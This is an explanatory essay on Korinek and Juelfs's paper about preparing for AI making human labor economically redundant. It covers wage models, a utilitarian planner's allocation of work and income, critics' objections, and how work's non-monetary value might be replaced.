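# Korinek and Juelfs on Preparing for a Possibly Non-Existent Future of Work

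## What would it mean for labor to become economically redundant?

*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, is an economics paper about how a society could distribute work and income if machines pushed wages too low to live on. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who specializes in AI, and Juelfs worked on research initiatives at the university's Darden School of Business. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, first released the paper as a working paper, in June 2022 according to Pethokoukis (2022) in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. The Centre for Economic Policy Research in London published it as a discussion paper on 5 July, and the Brookings Institution in Washington published it in August. These versions expand a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*,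 which Korinek (2026) dates to April 2024 in *Transformative AI*, the slides of a Bank of England lecture.

The argument starts from the economic account of wages, in which a firm keeps hiring as long as one more hour of work adds more to its output than the hour costs. In a competitive market, the wage therefore settles at labor's marginal product, the output added by the last hour of work. The labor share is the part of a country's income that people receive for working. The subsistence cost, written c₀, is the consumption a person needs to survive. Someone whose wage falls below it needs income from elsewhere, such as property or a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone regardless of income or work.

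### From falling wages to redundancy

The mildest of the paper's three concerns is labor-saving progress, meaning technological change that lowers the demand for labor at given prices. If people offer as much work as before, wages then fall in absolute terms even as output rises. This is a stronger claim than a falling labor share, because a worker whose pay grows by 1 percent a year while output grows by 3 percent still gets richer, despite receiving a smaller share of output. Real wages have already fallen for some groups. Korinek and Juelfs cite David Autor on stagnant or falling real wages among less-educated Americans, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attribute most of the declines to automation.

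Perfect substitutability of labor concerns only what technology can do. Write output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the amount of human labor and m the quantity of machines. Labor is perfectly substitutable if

for every ℓ > 0 and every m, some Δm exists with F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m).

Enough extra machines can then make up for the loss of all the workers. Δm has no upper limit, so a billion dollars' worth of equipment that replaced one cleaner would meet the condition, though no firm would buy it.

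Economic redundancy brings in the price. Korinek and Juelfs measure machines in units that cost 1 to use, which makes Δm the bill for the extra machines as well as their number. Labor is redundant in the strong form if

for every ℓ > 0 and every m, some Δm < c₀ℓ exists with F(ℓ, m) ≤ F(0, m + Δm).

Labor becomes economically redundant when machines that can replace workers cost less than keeping those workers alive. A weaker form of redundancy depends only on the wage, and holds if labor's marginal product, F_ℓ(ℓ, m), which sets the wage, is less than c₀, the cost of keeping a worker alive.

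In a competitive economy, strong redundancy implies weak redundancy. A very small amount of labor ℓ adds ℓF_ℓ to output. The machines that replace it add Δm times their marginal product, which is 1 because firms rent machines until the last one just earns back its cost. If the machines produce at least as much as the labor, then ℓF_ℓ ≤ Δm. Strong redundancy also requires Δm < c₀ℓ. Together these inequalities imply F_ℓ < c₀, so the wage is below subsistence.

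The reverse does not hold, and Korinek and Juelfs show this with an economy in which somebody has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. No quantity of machines can replace that person, so both perfect substitutability and strong redundancy fail. But the economy needs very little of this labor. Any additional worker would add less than c₀, and since any of them could press the switch, competition pushes the market wage below subsistence for everyone. So people may be unable to live on their wages even if some tasks will always need a human.

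Weak redundancy also depends on how many people offer to work. If generous benefits led enough people to stop working, the marginal product of the rest could rise back above c₀.

### The 40-year example

Suppose that machines can already replace one unit of human labor in its most expensive use at a cost of $1 billion, and that subsistence costs $1,000. Korinek and Juelfs then apply a broad version of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips have roughly doubled in performance every two years, and assume that the cost of the machines halves every two years. The cost would fall to $1,000 after log₂(1,000,000), or just under 20, halvings, which would take about 40 years.

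The 40 years in this example begin only once machines can perfectly substitute for labor, so they don't predict when that technology will exist. The example also assumes that the subsistence cost stays constant and that the machine's cost keeps halving at the same rate. The halving time matters more than either price. Starting with a machine a thousand times cheaper only cuts the wait to 20 years, whereas doubling the halving time to four years doubles it to 80.

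There is reason to doubt the two-year figure. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a comment on a later model by Restrepo, show that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. At 8 percent, the fall from $1 billion to $1,000 would take more than 160 years. They also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that human workers would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

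Better algorithms, however, could speed up the fall. According to estimates that Thompson and colleagues reproduce, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, and hardware efficiency contributed a further factor of 45. Together, these gains multiply to about a million, which matches the entire fall in the 40-year example in only nine years. But training a language model to a given standard is a much narrower task than replacing a worker, and algorithms also have theoretical limits.

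### Objections and replies

Korinek and Juelfs know of no physical or economic law that guarantees humans will always be better than machines at some things. They accept that humans may have such an innate advantage, as many people believe, but point out that the size of the brain limits human intelligence while machine intelligence keeps growing. To make labor redundant, machines would have to perform the tasks that have economic value, including those that take social and emotional intelligence, but they would not need consciousness or a soul. This argument establishes that labor could become redundant and leaves open how likely that is.

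For Korinek and Juelfs, whether labor is economically redundant depends on what jobs pay. An economy could have work for everyone at a wage nobody can live on. Economists tend to hear any talk of the end of work as the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken idea that an economy contains a fixed number of jobs. Korinek and Juelfs don't assume this, and they agree that workers who lose their jobs push wages down until it pays somebody to hire them again.

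The historical record is a harder objection to answer. Korinek and Juelfs cite the finding of Autor and colleagues that 63.5 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, and wages rose for most of the period since the Industrial Revolution. They reply that expecting this pattern to continue means extrapolating from only 250 years, and that before then living standards had barely moved for much of humanity. This reply is weak by itself, because those 250 years included many waves of automation. Their stronger argument is that displaced workers could always move to work that only humans could do, and no such work would remain if machines could perfectly substitute for labor. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, consists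 of drafting, reading, evaluating and deciding, so a machine that can do each of these can do the new work as soon as the job exists.

Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy that an economy without wages would have no customers. People could still buy things with income from capital, land or transfers. Demand also need not come from people, since machines could produce inputs for other machines, with server farms replacing agricultural farms.

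Nostalgic jobs are jobs that humans keep because customers want a human, even where a machine would be cheaper and better. The paper's examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Juelfs set three conditions for such jobs to survive. Customers must be able to tell a human from a machine. They must still prefer the human when the machine has an equal or better record, and Korinek and Juelfs doubt that they would for judges and drivers. Humans must also have enough income, from labor and capital together, to pay for one another's services. Even then, these jobs would support the general wage only if there were enough of them.

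Sport seems to meet the first two conditions easily. Thompson and colleagues use athletes as their example of work that computing power cannot replace, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. No one knows how far this extends to other work. Korinek and Suh find that enough nostalgic jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible, but they don't show that there would be enough. Korinek's 2026 slides sort the remaining roles for people by how long they might last. He lists trust and perceived human superiority among the temporary barriers, and human connection, sports and arts, religion and the oversight of AI among the fundamental ones.

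The best objection comes from trade theory. A country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade by specializing in what it is least bad at, which is its comparative advantage. By analogy, humans would always find something worth doing alongside superior machines. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and allows for very low wages, with no requirement that workers' output cover their subsistence. The reply is sound as far as it goes, because comparative advantage only secures a wage above zero, while redundancy depends on whether the wage is above c₀. Determining how far above zero the wage would settle requires a model.

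### Would wages fall faster than the cost of living?

Machines that make labor cheap should also make food and housing cheaper, so labor becomes redundant only if wages fall faster than the cost of subsistence. Korinek and Juelfs consider this likely if machines increasingly outperform humans at turning energy and raw materials into output, but they do not model it. Two later papers, the first of which Korinek co-wrote, provide most of what is needed to test the claim.

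Korinek and Suh divide all work into elementary tasks of differing complexity and assume that automation proceeds from the simplest to the most complex. Automation at first raises wages, because cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later it crowds workers into too few tasks and wages fall. Capital accumulation counteracts this fall by making labor scarce again, so wages depend on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster. Wages may rise forever if very complex tasks never run out, but they collapse if automation reaches every task, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a variant where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine.

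However, wages can collapse only to a certain floor. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, a constant that Korinek and Suh call A. With their parameter values, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. That would be a catastrophe for most households, but in a rich country it would not by itself reduce the average wage to bare subsistence.

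Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate every kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without bound. A worker is then worth the computing power he or she saves, and the wage converges to

W = A × CEU,

where A is the output that one more unit of computing power yields and CEU, the compute-equivalent unit, is the amount needed to replicate the worker's most demanding task. (Workers in jobs that nobody bothers to automate earn less than this.) Wages stop growing with the economy and the labor share goes to zero. Yet Restrepo writes that AGI "does not render labor redundant", and he proves that wages in total end up no lower than before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could wall themselves off in a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and come out ahead.

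Restrepo uses "redundant" differently from Korinek and Juelfs. By their definition, a worker in Restrepo's model is redundant whenever A × CEU is less than c₀, which can happen even if the wage is positive. They also price machines differently. Korinek and Juelfs's 40-year example uses the cost of replacing a worker and assumes that it falls indefinitely, whereas in Restrepo's model computing power costs what it could have earned in another use, which need not fall to zero in a growing economy.

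Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than it sounds because his proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power at all. Thompson and colleagues object that workers today already use a good deal of automation, and that moving to full automation might well hurt them. This objection also reconciles Restrepo with Korinek and Suh, in whose model wages collapse to A, the same wage workers would earn in an economy without machines. Full automation takes away the premium that workers earn from being scarce relative to a large stock of machines, but in both results they still earn at least what they could have produced alone.

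How much people could produce without AI depends on whether they have land and energy. Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and he grants that it fails if people in the AI-free zone must compete with AI for any others. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh get a more pessimistic result when they add an input in fixed supply. When that input earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even in the scenario where human tasks never run out. The wage floor also drops from 0.5 to 0.14 with the same parameter values.

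The claim that wages would fall faster than the cost of living is most plausible when machines compete for the same scarce inputs that people need for food and shelter. Neither later model includes a subsistence cost, and the claim remains a conjecture. Where it holds, the owners of land and energy grow richer as workers grow poorer, and the consequences depend largely on who those owners are.

### AI and wages by late 2026

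In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs described AI as "clearly nowhere near" able to do all human work. They wrote that humans were still essential for simple manual tasks that vary from case to case and for higher-order thinking that takes planning and an understanding of the world. Their examples of the state of the art were GPT-3, a language model, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They cited three forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI: 2029, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil; a median of 2040, from a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and even odds by the early 2060s, from AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues.

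The half of that description about thinking is now out of date. Korinek had his first demonstration of a modern chatbot in September 2022, a month after the Brookings version came out, and is quoted by Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, as saying that such systems were coming "much sooner than I had expected". By 2025 he was using AI to derive economic models and prove results in them. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, report that the heads of leading AI companies expect AI to match human intelligence within years, and some expect it within five. These executives have products to sell, but Korinek told Sablik that he thought their timelines were "not too wrong". Kurzweil's date, once the outlier, now falls within their range. Manual work is different. Korinek calls recent progress in robotics impressive, but perfect substitutability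 also requires machines that can do all physical work.

Wages and jobs show much less effect. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) call the labor-market effects so far "relatively muted", with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI. The working paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which shares its name with the AI company Anthropic. Its starting values suggest that the effects are small because people still use AI for few tasks. Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026 and that people use it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks.

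The American jobs report for November 2026 is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. Employers shed 6,000 jobs, but unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from the 4.5 percent that Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, gives for a year earlier. By Korinek and Juelfs's account, unemployment is the wrong measure because labor-saving progress shows up in pay. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that hourly wages grew 3 percent while inflation was 3.7 percent, a real loss of roughly 0.7 percent. But the labor force also shrank by a million over the year, and one year in which prices rose faster than pay is weak evidence of a lasting fall in the demand for labor.

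For the years to 2030 Korinek and colleagues work out three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
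| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the average wage rises. Managers, programmers and office workers earn slightly less in 2030 than in mid-2026, so progress is labor-saving for that group. Electricians and builders earn much more because the model leaves out robots. Nobody's wage falls close to subsistence. Total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to capital owners.

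## Who should stop working first, and how should income be shared?

If most of a country's income comes from machines, people need a claim to a share of it that doesn't depend on their work. To find out what the shares should be, Korinek and Juelfs imagine a utilitarian planner who allocates work and income to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, counting each person equally. The planner aims for the first-best, the best allocation that resources and technology allow. This setting has no problems of incentives, information or politics, so the planner knows what each person can produce and can tell them how much to work.

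### One person

Korinek and Juelfs begin with a single person who values consumption, c, and leisure. If ℓ is the share of their time that they work, their welfare is

U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ),

where c₀ is the subsistence cost. Both functions rise, but each extra unit of consumption or leisure adds less than the one before. Consumption comes from two sources:

c = wℓ + T.

Here w is what the person would produce by working all the time, and T is non-labor income, from capital, land, machines or transfers. Depending on w and T, the person ends up in one of three regions:

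- **Perish**, if T + w < c₀. Even working all the time doesn't pay for subsistence.
- **Do not work**, if T > c₀ and w is no higher than the reservation productivity, v′(1)/u′(T − c₀).
- **Work**, in all other cases. People with T below c₀ work out of need, and people with more than that work out of choice.

The reservation productivity is a ratio. The numerator, v′(1), is the utility someone with all their time free loses by giving up the first moment of leisure. The denominator, u′(T − c₀), is the utility someone living on T alone gains from one more unit of consumption. That gain is smaller when T is larger, so the reservation productivity rises with T.

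An example with my own numbers, not the paper's, shows how people move between the regions. Suppose welfare is ln(c − 10) + ln(1 − ℓ), so that subsistence costs 10 and the reservation productivity is T − 10. Someone with a productivity of 20 and no other income works three quarters of the time and consumes 15. If machines reduce their productivity to 12, they work more than 90 percent of the time to compensate, and if it falls below 10, they cannot earn enough to survive.

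Non-labor income changes this. If productivity falls to 5 and T is 10, the person works half the time, consumes 12.5 and is as well off as at the start. With a T of 15, they stop working and consume 15, as much as they used to earn.

### Many people

Next, Korinek and Juelfs consider I people who have the same tastes but differ in productivity. Output Y depends on the machines, m, and on everyone's work, with each hour weighted by the productivity of the person who works it. Autonomous output, Y₀, is what the machines produce when nobody works. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, Y/I, and assigns no work to anyone whose productivity is at or below

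w̄ = v′(1) / [u′(Y/I − c₀) × F_ℓ],

where F_ℓ is the output that one more unit of effective labor adds. This is the single person's reservation productivity again, with average consumption in place of T. Everyone above w̄ works, and the more productive work more.

Consumption is equal because moving a unit from someone who has more to someone who has less always raises total welfare. Work is unequal because an hour of leisure is worth as much to a less productive person as to a more productive one, but giving it to the less productive person reduces output less. In the paper's phrase, less productive people have a "comparative advantage in enjoying leisure".

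A second illustration, also not from the paper, applies the same welfare function to a cleaner with a productivity of 20 and a programmer with a productivity of 60. Output is Y₀ plus what the two produce. The reservation productivity is then each person's consumption minus 10.

| Autonomous output, Y₀ | Consumption of each | Cleaner's working time | Programmer's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
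| 20 | 30 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 140 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The cleaner stops working when Y₀ reaches 20. At that point each person consumes 30, and the 20 units the cleaner could add by working full time are no longer worth the lost leisure. The programmer stops when Y₀ reaches 140.

In this example, the machines' output ends work, whereas lower productivity without that output increases it. If Y₀ stays at zero and both productivities halve, each person's consumption falls from 25 to 15, and the planner makes the cleaner work 50 percent of the time and the programmer 83 percent.

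### Better off for being less productive

Under the planner, at Y₀ = 0, the cleaner and the programmer consume the same amount, but the cleaner has three times as much leisure and is therefore better off. Korinek and Juelfs accept this consequence and call it a stark reversal of what current institutions produce. Without a planner, the cleaner would work 75 percent of the time to consume 15, and the programmer would work 58 percent of the time to consume 35. Under the planner, the cleaner's advantage in leisure starts to shrink once the cleaner has stopped working and disappears when the programmer stops too.

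A planner who wanted to keep today's inequality would have to count some people's welfare more than others'. If θ is the weight on a person's welfare and u′ is the value to that person of a further unit of consumption, the planner distributes consumption so that θ × u′ is the same for everyone. We can therefore calculate the weights that would justify the actual distribution. Korinek and Juelfs assume a relative risk aversion of 2, which means that doubling someone's consumption cuts u′ to a quarter. In the United States, a person at the 90th percentile consumes about four times as much as a person at the 10th, so the planner would have to give the richer person about 4² = 16 times as much weight. The average American household consumes more than 71 times as much as people in extreme poverty in Central Africa, and would need about 5,000 times as much weight.

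The weight rises from 4 to 64 as risk aversion goes from 1 to 3. Korinek and Juelfs also set subsistence to zero, which keeps the weight low. But the calculation assumes that a planner chose the distribution freely. A planner who counted everyone equally would also leave some inequality if they had to pay people more to get them to work. The weight of 16 therefore overstates how much someone has to favor the rich to accept the American distribution.

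The planner's weights also affect who stops working first. If the planner in the example gives the programmer three times the cleaner's weight, both start out working 62.5 percent of the time and stop when Y₀ reaches 100. If the programmer's relative weight is higher than that, the programmer stops first. Korinek and Juelfs show that enough autonomous output ends work for everyone, whatever the weights.

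### Charoenwong's objections

Korinek presented the paper at a webinar in March 2023, where Ben Charoenwong, a finance professor at the National University of Singapore, responded to it. In *Discussion of “Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work”*, he asks whether a utilitarian view is appropriate at all. The result that all work eventually ends partly answers him because it doesn't depend on weighting everyone's welfare equally, although equal consumption and the order in which people stop working do. No set of weights will satisfy someone who thinks that people are entitled to what they produce.

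In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on one of Korinek's later papers, Weinzierl (2025) criticizes utilitarian theories of taxation on different grounds. He argues that taxes also serve to make the political and economic system legitimate, which can justify taxing the owners of capital even where it is inefficient. Legitimacy could also be a problem for the planner's allocation, since the programmer works three times as long as the cleaner for the same consumption and may not accept this.

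Charoenwong also thinks that several of the paper's conclusions hold only "by power of assumption". A basic income beats targeted support because, by assumption, everyone needs support, and subsidies for low-paid work do badly because machines already do the work better. This is right but less damaging than it sounds, because Korinek and Juelfs present these as conclusions about an economy where labor is redundant, and they agree that targeted benefits work better today. It matters more whether their results about work and consumption still hold under different assumptions.

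One such assumption is that even the first minute of work has some disutility. Many economic models assume that it has none, so people work at least a little at any wage. Charoenwong points out that the model has to depart from this for anyone to stop working completely. Korinek and Juelfs defend their choice by arguing that all work uses up valuable leisure. Korinek later told Sablik that labor must have some disutility, "otherwise we wouldn't have that in all of our economic models", which is circular if he meant it seriously. But the assumption makes little difference to the result. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood use a function in which the first minute has no disutility, and with that function working time would shrink toward zero without reaching it.

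The case for equal consumption is less robust because it assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth as much to a busy person as to one with plenty of free time. If the things people most want to buy take time to enjoy, as travel does, the planner would give more to those who don't work. The model also leaves out any satisfaction people get from their jobs.

Charoenwong also objects that Korinek and Juelfs take non-labor income, T, as given, although what people earn from land, capital or robots depends on the rest of the economy. The objection applies only to the model with one person. With many people, T drops out and the planner divides up everything the machines produce.

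However, the model still takes the number of machines as given. Charoenwong criticizes a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which Korinek and Juelfs cite on automation and wages, for leaving out capital accumulation and the incentives to develop new technology. The same criticism applies to Korinek and Juelfs's own model. Charoenwong's counterexample is Japan, which he thinks has so many robots because it has so few workers. If he is right, paying people to stop working would make labor scarcer and speed up automation, an effect the model can't capture.

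He also asks who owns the robots, and whether anyone would fund them if they expected the government to tax the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood partly answer these questions by adding saving and unequal ownership of capital. They find that equal consumption is still first-best at every date in an economy where capital produces everything. A government could come close to this without distorting saving by taxing all consumption at a very high, constant rate and paying out the revenue equally. If it can't set the rate that high, it has to trade equality off against investment.

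But the consumption tax is harmless in Korinek and Juelfs's model because it amounts to a levy on the wealth people own at the start, which they can no longer decide not to create. Charoenwong's objection still holds because it concerns people who have yet to decide whether to build the machines, and a tax of this kind could strongly affect that decision.

### A benchmark without incentives

Korinek and Juelfs use the planner's allocation as a benchmark, not a policy proposal. They call the first-best world "Panglossian" and admit that it ignores incentives and missing information. Korinek's webinar slides describe even a universal basic income as "far from implementing the first-best allocation". Charoenwong agrees that the thought experiments set a good benchmark. The fact that a real government couldn't carry out the plan is therefore not an objection to the analysis. But Korinek and Juelfs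 also use the benchmark to criticize real institutions, such as welfare systems that force people with low productivity to work. The strength of that criticism depends on how much of the result holds when the planner can't observe what people are able to do.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) studies a planner with this problem. The economy has cognitive and manual workers, and the planner again counts everyone equally, but neither group may gain by imitating the other. This constraint matters in the example of the cleaner and the programmer. At Y₀ = 0, the cleaner has to produce 5 units and receives 25. The programmer could pass for a cleaner by also producing 5 units, which would take a twelfth of the programmer's time. The two would then produce 10 units together, half of what they need to survive.

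To prevent this, the planner has to make the programmer at least as well off as they would be if they posed as a cleaner. The programmer would do the cleaner's work faster, so they can't end up worse off than the cleaner. The paper's odd consequence therefore disappears once people can hide their productivity.

The problem also fades as machines produce more. At Y₀ = 140, nobody works and both consume 70, so neither gains by pretending. The first-best is therefore a better guide to an economy where labor is already redundant than to the years before, when some people have to stop working before others.

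The least productive workers in those years may also not be today's lowest earners. Charoenwong criticizes the paper for treating labor almost entirely as one class and neglecting the skill premium, the extra pay of skilled workers. Workers in the paper differ in productivity, but machines change what each of them adds to output by the same proportion, so their ranking stays fixed. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual ones. Korinek mentioned to Pethokoukis in 2022 the concern that the latest AI might mainly threaten high-skilled jobs, and in the scenarios for 2030 that he later developed with colleagues, cognitive workers lose ground to everyone else. If AI cut the programmer's productivity from 60 to 10 and left the cleaner's at 20, the planner would let the programmer stop first, at Y₀ = 30, and keep the cleaner working until Y₀ = 60.

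## What could replace the meaning and structure that work provides?

In the model so far, a job pays a wage and takes up time, and nothing else about it matters. Korinek and Juelfs next add work amenities, meaning whatever work gives or costs a person apart from pay and lost leisure. Identity, meaning, structure and company are positive amenities, while danger, pollution and strain are negative ones. A person's amenities are a = αℓ, where ℓ is their working time and α is how much they get out of the work itself. For people who dislike their work, α is negative. Welfare becomes

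U = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ) + x(αℓ),

where x rises with amenities at a decreasing rate. The planner then gives no work to anyone whose productivity is at or below

w̄(α) = [v′(1) − αx′(0)] / [u′(Y/I − c₀) × F_ℓ].

This is the reservation productivity from the simpler model with a new term, αx′(0), which is the enjoyment a person gets from the first moment of work. The term lowers the reservation productivity for people who like working and raises it for people who don't, so the planner phases out unproductive and unpleasant work first.

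If α is above v′(1)/x′(0), the first moment of work is worth more to the person than the leisure it replaces. The reservation productivity is then negative, so the planner always keeps this person working at least a little, even if they produce nothing.

### The price of a lost job

Korinek and Juelfs measure what a job is worth to someone by the payment z that would leave them equally well off with no work at all:

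U(T + z, 0, 0) = U(T + wℓ, ℓ, αℓ).

People who get nothing from their job except pay need less than their wage to make up for losing it, because they also get their leisure back. People who like the work enough need more. In an example that isn't from the paper, suppose welfare is ln(c − 10) + ln(1 − ℓ) + ln(1 + αℓ), productivity is 20, and the person has no other income. The threshold v′(1)/x′(0) is then 1.

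| α | Working time | Pay | Payment needed to stop (z) | Working time at zero productivity, if other income covers subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 0.40 |

Korinek and Juelfs are right that anyone who would need more than their pay to stop working must have an α above the threshold. They also say in their proof that the reverse holds, but the middle row is a counterexample. The person in that row would work a quarter of the time for free and works the other hours for the money, yet would give up the job for less than it pays.

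For some people, z doesn't exist. Korinek and Juelfs describe someone who finds their job so meaningful that no amount of consumption could make up for losing it, and who should therefore keep working however rich society becomes. Whether such people can exist depends on the shape of u. If u is a logarithm, as in the table, enough consumption can make up for losing any job. With the relative risk aversion of 2 that Korinek and Juelfs use to measure inequality, consumption can raise welfare only up to a ceiling, so it can't make up for losing a job that lifts someone's welfare above that ceiling.

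Korinek and Juelfs suggest that most workers would accept less than their wage to give up work. They cite the polling company Gallup, which reported in 2022 that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide, and 65 percent in the United States, were not engaged or actively disengaged at work. This is weak evidence, because engagement reflects how people feel about the job they have, whereas z depends on how that job compares with having none. A bored clerk may still rely on the office for company and a reason to get up.

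In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked the question more directly, in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers stated how much guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would make them leave their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. The median amount was 80 percent among those who value their work for its own sake and 70 percent among those who work mainly for the pay. So Korinek and Juelfs are probably right about the majority, but disengagement isn't the reason, since 81 percent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. Like the person in the middle row, people can enjoy a job and still give it up for less than it pays.

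These answers are hypothetical, and they understate how much people would want to be paid not to work at all. People motivated by status asked for the least, a median of 60 percent, but 55 percent of them would then start a business, look for another job or do something similar.

The survey also makes the planner's task harder, because Jacobs finds non-monetary motives about equally often at every income level. Low pay is therefore a poor guide to who would miss their work least. Automation also may not start with the work people like least. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful jobs are with how exposed they are to automation. The most exposed jobs were the less satisfying ones in estimates from 2013, but that relationship disappears in estimates from 2023, which take in large language models. The exposed occupations in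 the 2023 estimates include teachers and therapists.

### When should a government pay people to work?

People who enjoy their work don't need a government to make them do it, so Korinek and Juelfs look for cases where people's own choices go wrong.

Work has externalities, which are effects on others that market prices don't reflect. Colleagues keep each other company, and an economy with satisfactory jobs may be more politically stable. On the negative side, commuters slow each other down, and someone who works hard to gain status lowers the status of others.

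An internality is an effect on the worker's own welfare that the worker misjudges. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a man who tells himself that work is critical to his happiness when he would be happier spending more time with his family. They also imagine the opposite case, in which someone spends his days lonely when he would be happier in a job with regular hours and company.

The optimal subsidy for a person's work combines both effects:

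s = {ᾱx̄′(ā) + [αx′(a) − α̂x′(â)]} / u′(c).

The first term is the externality. ā stands for the amenities that everyone shares, ᾱ for how much this person's work adds to them, and x̄′(ā) for the value of adding a little more. The term in square brackets is the internality, the true benefit of a little more work minus the benefit the worker perceives. The hats mark the worker's own estimates. Dividing by u′(c), the value of one more unit of consumption, converts the total from welfare into goods. If the result is negative, the subsidy becomes a tax.

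If a person judges the benefits of their work correctly and the work has no effect on others, no subsidy is justified, however much the person loves the work and however little it pays. Where there is an externality, the subsidy it justifies grows as people get richer, because the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c), falls.

This is the basis of the paper's case against making benefits conditional on work. Korinek and Juelfs cite proposals in Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) and Daniel Susskind's *A World Without Work* (2020) to pay people on condition that they contribute to the social good, for instance through public works or by earning social credits. A related proposal would penalize companies that don't hire a certain number of workers per million dollars of profit. By the formula, such conditions make sense only if externalities or internalities are large and positive, and people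 disagree about what they are. Korinek and Juelfs object to letting some people impose their view on others, and ask whether there are cheaper ways to get the same benefits than making people work.

A defender of Lee and Susskind could answer that if taxpayers resent paying people who do nothing in return, a duty to contribute might keep the payments politically secure, which would be an externality in the paper's sense. The formula allows for this benefit but can't settle the question, because nobody has measured ᾱ. It also prescribes a different subsidy for each person, based on mistakes the person doesn't know they are making, and no government has that information. A uniform work requirement would wrongly push the man who neglects his family toward more work.

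However, the paper's model leaves out the cost of organizing work. In the model, anyone who enjoys working can do so, even at zero productivity. A real firm won't hire someone who adds less than the cost of supervising them, so people with a basic income who want to work for its own sake might not find an employer.

### Job loss and retirement

Korinek and Juelfs use research on job loss to identify what work gives people. They cite a 2015 review of the research by the sociologist Jennie Brand, who found that losing a job harms people's psychological and physical well-being, makes them withdraw from social life, disrupts their families and leads their children to do worse at school. These harms could justify subsidizing work, because some fall on other people and workers may not foresee all of them.

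But retirees also stop working, and Korinek and Juelfs cite research by Raquel Fonseca and colleagues finding that retirement, on average, makes people happier and more satisfied with their lives. They attribute this to the belief that retirees have earned their rest, and to the customs and institutions that surround retirement. They infer that a society could prepare for the end of work with a new public narrative, in which humanity has accomplished its economic mission and retires. The society would also need new customs and institutions to provide identity, meaning and company.

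Korinek and Juelfs call it a conjecture that such alternatives would eventually serve society better than encouraging work, and nothing in their model supports it. The model takes α and ᾱ as given, and includes neither a way for a narrative to change them nor another source of the same benefits.

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from people who were already out of work when they reached retirement age. Their well-being can rise at that point even if their income and daily routine stay the same and the only change is that nobody expects them to work any more, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who don't work or don't need to.

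The same review also suggests an explanation that Korinek and Juelfs leave out. Retirees do well as long as they chose to retire, and choice matters in the other groups too. A new narrative can't give people that choice. Retirement also has drawbacks, including a risk of cognitive decline and possibly a small loss of purpose, though volunteering and similar activities help with both.

### Two experiments with paid work

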